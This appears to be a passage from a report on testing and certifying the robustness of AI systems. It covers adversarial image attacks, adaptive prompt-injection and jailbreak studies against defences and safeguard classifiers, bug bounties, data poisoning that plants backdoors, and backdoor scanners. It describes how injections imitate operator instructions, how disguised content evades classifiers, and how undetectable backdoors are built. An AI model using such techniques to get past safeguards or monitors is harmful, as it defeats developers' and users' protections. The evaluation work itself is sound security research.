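Purification is meant to remove the attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier. Simple versions compress the image or add noise. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested both on images that AI agents read from web pages. Against an attacker who didn't know about the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. When the attacker designed the changes to survive the processing, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1%, respectively. The test used only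 60 pages, but the drop is far larger than the margin of error.

More elaborate purifiers add noise and then remove it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. This resembles the denoiser version of randomized smoothing, without the vote that produces a certificate. Diffusion purifiers are hard to test for reasons that have little to do with robustness. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against them to vanishing or exploding gradients, heavy memory use and large randomness. BPDA also works badly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that treating the purifier as a step that changes nothing gives the wrong gradient, because a diffusion purifier visibly changes even clean images.

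Testers who calculated the full gradient found much lower accuracy. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) measured 24.06% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one purifier, GDMP, under attack at 8/255, which is 51.53 percentage points below the figure reported for it against BPDA. DiffPure, a better-known purifier, scored higher when *ADBM* (2024) re-tested it, with 90.49% accuracy on clean images and 45.83% on attacked ones.

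Such tests take a lot of computing time. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that one limited attack on a diffusion purifier took about 2,000 GPU hours. An assessor with a modest budget would probably stop too early and overstate the defence's robustness. The paper also found that the purifier's randomness caused some unattacked images to be misclassified and complicated comparisons with other defences.

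Detection leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second program that rejects suspicious images. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors in 2017. An attacker who knows the detector can search for an image that fools both programs. Tramèr and colleagues found another approach effective against many detectors. They altered the target image until the network's internal values for it nearly matched those for a natural image from another class, which leaves little difference to detect.

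*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard benchmark is unrealistic because even simple detectors catch nearly all of AutoAttack's images at a perturbation limit of 8/255. This criticism is fair for attackers who run AutoAttack unchanged, but it doesn't show that detectors work, because AutoAttack isn't designed to evade them.

### Commercial systems and physical objects

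Attackers usually can't inspect a commercial product's weights, but this offers little protection against altered images sent as files. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used ordinary PGD on several public models that link images to text, then submitted the altered images to commercial assistants, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make six models misidentify a person or accept a prohibited image, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. The assistants misread the images and answered accordingly, so training them to refuse harmful requests does not help. A real attacker could also try several versions in private and publish only one that works.

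On the road, the attacker controls a printed sign or sticker instead of a file, and it has to work as the distance, angle and light change. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first success against a commercial car's sign reader in real driving conditions. The broadest test since then, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), had more mixed results. It reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the camera and tried them on four car models from 2023 and 2024.

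The researchers drove each car towards stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, starting beyond the distance at which the car recognised a clean sign. All the cars recognised the clean signs every time. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign, car and the model used to design the sticker, two worked in all three runs and 28 never worked, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks designed on one research model and tested on another.

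With only three runs per combination, the success rates are very uncertain. At 95% confidence, a sticker that failed in all three runs could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, and one that worked in all three could have a rate as low as 37%. The tests also didn't measure performance at night, in rain or at normal driving speeds. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign recognition, so the tests do show that some unmodified research attacks can hide a stop sign from a car on sale.

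Wang and colleagues think that memory may explain much of the low success rate. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, even when it then stayed hidden for a minute, and cleared it only after driving past. A sticker meant to hide a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. Suppose there are 20 such moments and the sticker has an independent 90% chance of working at each. Its chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach is then 0.9^20, or about 12%. A fake sign needs to fool the car only once, so even a 10% chance at each of the 20 moments gives it an 88% chance of success.

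Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the only car that the stickers fooled had memory and the only car without it resisted every attack. Assessors can't infer an attack's success rate on a vehicle from its success rate on single images, which can overstate or understate it.

### What testing toolkits automate

Assessors can run these attacks with existing software. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes an early toolkit in which a single command runs the fast gradient sign method with a chosen ε and keeps pixel values within their valid range. IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) offers a larger set of attacks and defences. The user supplies a model, labelled images and a limit on the changes, and the toolkit calculates the gradients and produces the altered images. The RobustBench library provides pretrained robust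 models for comparison.

This makes testing easy and repeatable, and it exposes bad defences. Two defences on the early RobustBench list had appeared at major conferences, yet their robust accuracy under AutoAttack was below 0.3%. Every release of a classifier should undergo at least this much testing, and a failure is good grounds for refusing a certificate.

IBM Research's *Preparing deep learning for the real world* recommends treating AI models like cars, with collision tests and safety certification. But collision tests are not redesigned to exploit each car's weaknesses, whereas attacks on classifiers have to be tailored to each defence. Someone must study the defence and work out which part to attack and what the search should maximise. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this work cannot be automated. RobustBench's maintainers agree that adaptive tests are hard to standardise, but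 they argue that a fixed attack can estimate robustness accurately if the benchmark restricts the kinds of model it accepts. The stable results for adversarially trained networks support this argument, and the diffusion purifiers show that the estimates can be inaccurate for models outside those restrictions.

A certificate needs a known error rate, which a toolkit cannot provide. Sampling error can be calculated, and for a score of 75.28% on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 it is less than one percentage point. No formula gives the error from using too weak an attack, and for GDMP that error was more than 50 points. As with PROSAC, a certificate based on AutoAttack would have to name the attack, whereas the traffic-sign certificate covers every change within the limit.

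Language models may eventually take over some of the work of designing adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code for 51 defences and asked them to write attacks. The best agent broke 21% of the defences. Another agent broke 75% of a set of 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises, so untidy research code was a large part of the difficulty. These March 2025 results surely understate what current agents can do. An assessor could use such an agent without trusting it, because it is easy to check whether an attack works.

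## Attack experiments on language models and AI agents

Researchers can specify exactly what the attacker may change and what counts as a success when they test an image classifier, but they can rarely specify both when they test a language model. This applies to jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user, and to prompt injection, where the attacker is an outsider.

### Why text attacks are hard to specify

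A limit such as 8/255 per pixel value works because the attacker starts from a given image and has to stay close to it. Text has no such measure of closeness, and a jailbreaker has no fixed starting point. They can tell a long story, switch languages or build up to the request over several turns. The set Δ of permitted alterations then contains every text the model accepts.

Deciding whether an attack succeeded also takes judgement. Whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, for example, depends on its accuracy and detail, and testers usually leave that decision to another language model, which can be wrong. In one experiment in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the attacking program raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

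Prompt injection adds the problem that data and instructions share one channel. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a program that sends email. When it opens a web page, the page's text joins the same sequence of tokens as the user's request. A conventional database program can receive a command and a customer's name separately, so it never runs the name as a command. A language model relies only on its training to distinguish text it should obey from text it shouldn't. Developers can't simply forbid it to follow instructions from outsiders, because a user may well ask an agent to "do what this email asks".

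Automated attacks are less reliable on text than on images because a word can't change by a small amount, so gradients give only rough guidance. The best-known gradient attack on language models, GCG, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise 20 tokens. Human experts routinely do better by trial and error. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

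### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published tests of twelve defences. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had used fixed lists of old attacks or generic programs with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. Every attack repeats the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the system's response, keeping the best attempts and improving on them. The loop took four forms:

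- The gradient attack was GCG, which they used on one defence.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes attacks and training adjusts its weights towards whatever scored well. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each target.
- In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- For human attacks, they ran an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

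Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences. The gap between adaptive and static attacks was largest for two defences that only change the prompt: Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, had success rates as low as 1% against these defences. Adaptive search raised the rates above 95% for both.

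The 1% figure comes from using Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model that its developers had already trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, static attacks succeeded on that model only 5% of the time. The table shows results for two more widely used models. GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack, with or without a defence.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack success, GPT-5 Mini |
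|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

Each search figure is based on about 80 scenarios, so differences of a few points mean little. The drop from 75% to 47% for Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini is too large to be sampling error alone. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger search budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini as well, but did not test this.

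In each of the 29 scenarios that both the competitors and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could attempt a scenario and the search ran once. The best single participant who tried all 29 scored 75%. Most individual attempts failed. On GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded in any of the published comparisons, with or without a defence.

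### Why each kind of defence failed

Changes to the prompt failed because they only emphasised the user's task. A successful injection often presented the attacker's action as a necessary part of that task, so the emphasis didn't exclude it. A third prompting defence, RPO, uses an optimised instruction that blocks known jailbreaks. The reinforcement learning attack beat RPO in 98% of cases, and the gradient attack beat it in 96%.

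The defences Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on attacks collected beforehand, unlike the adversarial training that worked for image classifiers. Adaptive attacks succeeded in every case tested against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and in 96% of cases against MetaSecAlign, whose developers had reported a 2% success rate for attacks. Many of the adaptive attacks imitated the system operator's instructions.

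Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters designed to recognise malicious text. The injections that got past them tended to read like ordinary office notices, which are hard to recognise as malicious out of context. Stricter filters would block more harmless text, and some of these four already block too much of it. With PIGuard, the most resistant of the four, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

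The last two defences depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as safe if the key comes back. The attack produced wording that passed this test but redefined the real task. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls both times. On Llama 3.3 70B, the attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. Certifiers should assume that attackers know a defence's design, because they may learn it from a publication or a former employee.

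Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside material, because most of their attacks were certain to fail against them. Such defences restrict the system around the model rather than improve the model's judgement, and they limit the tasks an agent can do.

### Stronger models and stronger attackers

Tests in 2026 mostly confirmed these results. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an adaptive benchmark that needs few queries, PIGuard blocked all static attacks on GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the defended model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary program code checked each response before delivery and leaked nothing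 in 15,000 attacks. The 3/n rule would put its failure rate at no more than 0.02%, but that rule doesn't hold against an attacker who searches for gaps. The filter's designers also knew which secrets to protect, whereas a filter for harmful answers would have no complete list to check against.

Newer models resist old attacks much better. Attacks carried over from Gray Swan Arena, a public competition in which people attack leading models, succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports this figure, citing Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Kurakin and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, tested whether the low figure means that the problem is solved.

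The attacker consists of sixteen AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and see each other's best attempts. Each agent may query the target 20 times, for a total of 320 queries. In each of 100 invented scenarios, the attack succeeds if the target takes an action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a tutor. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt.

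| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

An assessor using the weaker attacker would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score, but the model failed a third of the scenarios against the stronger attacker with the full budget. The attacker's access also matters. Argon's resistance rate fell from 100% to 92% when Gemini 3.8 Flash could read Argon's reasoning.

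These figures don't show how often an attacker could do damage. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions to separate obeying an outsider from recognising harm, and a model that records a blood pressure reading may still refuse to delete files. They argue that an attacker could combine several harmless steps into a harmful sequence, which is plausible, but they didn't test this. They also switched off the defences that Google places around its models. In a smaller test with those defences on, a weaker attacker with 25 queries succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. The tests differed in too many other ways to show how much the defences contributed.

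Developers can use the same kind of attacker in training. Kurakin and colleagues describe GPT-Red, a 2026 system in which an attacking model competes with the defending model to make the defender more robust. This is closer to the adversarial training that has remained effective for images. Developers will probably need to repeat the training as attackers improve.

### Safeguard classifiers and bug bounties

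Classifiers that monitor the conversation have the strongest evidence of any jailbreak defence. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the ones they developed at Anthropic. They start with a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model generates examples of each, which they then have translated, reworded and disguised for variety. One classifier learns to judge the user's prompt. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any token.

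A prototype was tested in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding faults. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on the vast majority of questions in a domain. The targets were ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 of the 405 people invited took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. No submission got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

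That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and running costs by 23.7%, and it blocked over 95% of a large set of automated attacks, but the bounty participants never attacked it. The paper's summary reports the thousands of hours of attacks on the prototype alongside the improved version's refusal and cost figures, so a buyer could easily miss that they describe different systems.

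A public trial followed in February 2025, with eight levels that each posed a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so over the next two days, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

Attackers had learned to get past the earlier classifiers by splitting up or disguising harmful content so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked suspicious by itself. The successor systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore use a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. To save money, all traffic first goes through a linear probe, a very cheap check that takes a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model has already computed while answering. Only about 5.5%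 of traffic goes on to the expensive classifier.

They count a break as high-risk if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk breaks | Breaks per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Running cost relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
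| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages with linear probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The impressive fall in cost removes the main practical objection to such classifiers, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the last system were no more robust than the first, it would break about 3.7 times on average in 198,000 queries, and at most once about 12% of the time. Attackers' queries also aren't independent, which widens the uncertainty.

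Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some for the version without the probe, using substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak therefore doesn't show that none exists, even after more than half a million queries.

Disguising requests to get past the classifiers can make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 32.3% and 49% with two of the disguises that attackers had used. The loss varies by disguise, so attackers will look for ones that reduce accuracy less.

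### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested the leading developers' safeguards for several years. Its *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* states that the team has found jailbreaks for every model it has tested, and introduces a fully automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to the accompanying paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), Anthropic's classifiers reveal only whether they flagged a query, and earlier automated attacks had failed against them. The new technique triggers many flags, so developers may detect it by examining an account's queries together instead of one at a time.

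The institute's results also show that attacks now take more time and effort. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

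This protection is narrow. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, reports that the same model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. The talk attributes the improvements to effort and investment rather than to more capable models. A developer that protects one domain well may have done little for the rest, so a certificate has to name the domain it covers.

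Developers' figures and those of outside testers can both be correct because they measure different things. A success rate below 1% on carried-over attacks shows how often reused attacks work, while the institute measures how long experts take to find new ones. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system needs the institute's kind of figure at least as much as the developer's, but published examples are harder to find and usually cover only a few models.

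### "No attack works" or "attacks cost too much"

Nasr and colleagues apply the standard of computer security, under which a defence fails if any attack within the threat model succeeds. They count a successful attack however much computation it takes, so they don't consider a defence secure just because breaking it takes a cluster of processors a day. Cryptography can meet this standard because breaking its best codes would take more computation than anyone could carry out, but no language model comes close. Experiments can't show that a defence meets the standard, because they can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it.

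The other standard asks whether an attack costs more than it gains. Let F be the cost of finding an attack, n the number of times the attacker uses it, c the cost of each use and p its chance of success. The cost per success is then:

(c + F/n) / p.

Suppose that finding a prompt injection takes 30 hours of work worth $3,000, each email carrying it costs a tenth of a cent, and 1% of the emails succeed. With 10,000 emails, each success costs about $30. With a million, each costs 40 cents. The 30 hours an attacker needs may therefore be enough to protect a system that few people use but not a popular one, particularly if attackers share what they find.

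People seeking weapons are not mainly after money, and a determined group is unlikely to give up after 30 hours. Sharma and colleagues argue that imperfect safeguards still help, because a complex process has many steps. Based on their most successful participant, they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation, which they present only as an illustration, overstates the protection because it assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't retry or look elsewhere.

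An assessor can certify how much effort and resources testers spent attacking a system and what they achieved. For example, a certificate might record that six named specialists, who knew the design of the safeguards and had 200 hours and 50,000 queries each, found no method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight listed questions from a particular version. A regulator or buyer can then judge whether that is enough for the intended use. The assessor can't certify that no attack works. Nor can they certify that an attack would take more than it gains, because they don't know what a success is worth to every possible attacker.

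### How to measure attacker effort

An assessor can count queries exactly but has to estimate hours. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into short periods, counted the periods in which each participant was active and adjusted the total using a survey. Their estimate of 4,720 hours has a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and they warn that self-reported hours may make the estimate too high.

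Adding up all testers' hours also makes a system look harder to break than it is for a skilled attacker. The latest Anthropic system had one high-risk break in 1,736 hours. If breaks occurred at a constant rate, the rule for one failure (4.7/n) would give at least 370 hours per break, but the person who found the break took 30. Most of the total came from people who found nothing. An assessor should therefore report the time each successful tester needed, along with the testers' experience, and give the total separately.

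Test conditions can make attacks easier or harder than in real life. In Anthropic's public trial, a program immediately showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, although in normal service it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them. On the other hand, the prizes were small compared with what a state or a criminal group might spend. Sharma and colleagues paid bounties for answers with only half the usual detail, so participants had less reason to look for better ones.

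Testers should attack the whole product as customers receive it. In the first bounty, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, and for a while this looked like a universal jailbreak. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

Any measurement of effort also goes out of date as attacking models improve. Gemini 4 Argon's score fell from 100% to 87% when a stronger model attacked it with the same number of queries. A certificate should name the attacking model and expire after a fixed period, or earlier if a much stronger attacker becomes available.

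### What red-teaming toolkits cover

Most of the experiments above use a few shared tools:

| Tool | What it tests | Source of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Whether a model gives harmful answers | Fixed requests, to which testers can add their own attacks |
| AgentDojo | Agents with office, chat, travel and banking tools | Fixed injections, or the tester's own |
| InjecAgent | Agents with tools, including harmful actions | Fixed injections |
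| WASP | Agents that browse the web | Fixed injections |
| Prompt Siren | Prompt injection | Adaptive program with public code |
| *AutoDojo* | Defences against prompt injection | Adaptive program with a small query budget |
| Gray Swan Arena | Leading models | People in a public competition |

Fixed injections are useful for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old fault, and a system that fails them should not get a certificate. But passing them is now weak evidence that a system is secure. Kurakin and colleagues report that leading models have resisted nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, InjecAgent and WASP since autumn 2025.

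Adaptive tools are harder to obtain because researchers often withhold the code to prevent misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attacker that others could reproduce, in Prompt Siren. It succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, while their own version succeeded in 6. An assessor with only public tools would therefore have missed at least four working attacks. To find them, the assessor would need to build better tools or hire people who can find attacks without them.

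## Inspecting training data and model internals

Ordinary tests are unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger, so assessors have looked for ways to detect backdoors from the training data and the numbers inside the model.

### How much poisoned data an attack needs

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute.

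Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained the largest on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text, each made of the opening of an ordinary document, a fixed trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

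The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The attack worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, even though the 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest and 0.00016% for the largest.

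In a follow-up, the group resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the group fine-tuned the finished model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger.

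The figure of 250 may not hold for other behaviours or larger models. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and the leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The harmful behaviour appeared only in the fine-tuning experiments, where an attacker has to tamper with a smaller and more closely controlled dataset. A filter for random text might also remove the gibberish documents, although an attacker with a subtler aim could write documents that read normally.

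Spot checks of the data are nearly useless for finding so few poisoned documents. The largest training set would contain about 155 million documents if each were as long as a poisoned one. An assessor who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. The certified defence that splits the data among many voting models is unrealistic at this scale, as explained earlier, so researchers have turned to inspecting the finished model.

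### How backdoor scanners work

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) sorts backdoor scanners by what they examine. Three kinds matter most here.

Trigger reconstruction works backwards from the bad behaviour. For an image classifier, the scanner looks for a small patch that turns every image into the same class t. If m marks the pixels that the patch covers and p is its pattern, the scanner searches for the m and p that minimise

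average of L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ·|m|.

The first term is small when the patch works on most images, and the second is small when the patch is small. The scanner repeats the search for every class. If "speed limit" needs a patch of 20 pixels and every other class needs hundreds, someone may have planted a trigger for "speed limit".

Searching for a trigger is harder in text, where gradients are less useful for finding it. BAIT, a scanner for language models, searches for the attacker's chosen output instead. Training a model to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger makes each word of that sentence strongly predict the next, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible first word, after a range of harmless prompts. It flags the model if one continuation is nearly certain at every step, whatever the prompt.

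Activation analysis examines a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Suppose an attacker has added pictures of other signs, each with a yellow square, to the training images labelled "stop". The network may label these pictures "stop" because of the square, and their activations then form a separate cluster from those of real stop signs. The method works only if the assessor has some inputs that contain the trigger, in this case the yellow square.

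Weight analysis looks for backdoors without running the model. It calculates summary statistics for each layer's weights, such as the mean, the spread and the largest values, and passes them to a classifier trained on many models known to be clean or backdoored. A scan can take seconds, but someone first has to build that collection of models.

### What the TrojAI programme measured

The largest test of these methods was TrojAI, a programme of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity that began work in 2020. Research teams submitted scanners, and NIST ran them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives most results as an AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a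 randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect scanner gets 1.

| Type of model and date of the test | Weight statistics | Trigger reconstruction, best team listed |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
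| Malware detectors, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | not listed | 1.00 |

Weight analysis got worse as models grew, because the changes that make up a backdoor can spread across more weights in a large network. Trigger reconstruction was less affected by model size but needed much more computing time.

An assessor cannot tell from a scanner's AUC alone how many clean models it would reject. Suppose that 5% of clean models score higher than every backdoored model and the other 95% score lower. The AUC is then 0.95, which is high, but any threshold low enough to catch even one backdoored model would also reject at least 5% of the clean ones.

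Scanners also did worse on models unlike those their developers had prepared for. When the evaluators ran image scanners from one round on models from two others, many that had done well in their own round did poorly, although one team's later entries did better. In the language-model round, four teams had a perfect AUC on the official test, where every backdoor worked at least 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. This is a serious gap, because an unreliable backdoor is still useful to an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly. However, most scanners for question-answering models lost less than 0.05 AUC on weaker backdoors.

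False alarms persisted throughout the programme. Some clean models respond to accidental patterns much as a backdoored model responds to its trigger. For example, a grassy background can fool a vision model that has learned to associate cows with grass. Flagging such a model as sabotaged is a false alarm, but a buyer would probably still want to know about the weakness.

### Language-model scanners in 2026

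Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for open-weight models. It generates text from the suspect model without a prompt, because the model may repeat poisoned text it has memorised, and searches that text for triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 models that had been trained to give a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. These are good results, but with so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, by the calculation for clean test runs in the section on random sampling.

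The scanner depends on the model leaking its poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

A scanner that screens a large library also has to keep false alarms very rare. *TokenScanner* (2026), which checks small add-on files for image generators, caught 96.55% of the backdoored files and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the clean ones. At those rates, if one file in a thousand had a backdoor, fewer than one in a hundred flagged files would be backdoored. Another scanner, described in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), marked clean models as suspicious in a first trial on three backdoored and five clean models. During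 development, a harmless tutorial on text encoding triggered it.

Few scanners have been tested against attackers who know how they work. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found part of the trigger phrase from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. Khilar then trained eight more backdoored models with a penalty designed to defeat the method. In each of these models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place, but no longer in the overall ranking the scanner relies on.

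Some poisoned models have no trigger to reconstruct. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran a trigger-reconstruction scanner on 18 models poisoned to give biased answers on a whole topic. The scanner extracted fragments of the biased text from all 18 but flagged none, and their median suspicion score was slightly lower than that of the clean models. Triggers can also take forms that a search for a phrase will miss. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. The batch-size trigger described earlier is not in the input.

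### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners will not solve the whole problem if an attacker can hide a backdoor as securely as a cryptographic key. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves two results of this kind.

The first concerns assessors who can only query the model. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. If part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, the modified model returns the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it returns the original classifier's answer. To find an input on which the modified model differs from the original, an assessor would have to forge a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient test can do this, however many queries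 it makes. But someone who inspects the weights may notice the added signature check.

The second result covers assessors who have the weights and the training data, but only for certain kinds of model. These models start with a layer of random weights that training never changes. Each unit in that layer computes a feature such as

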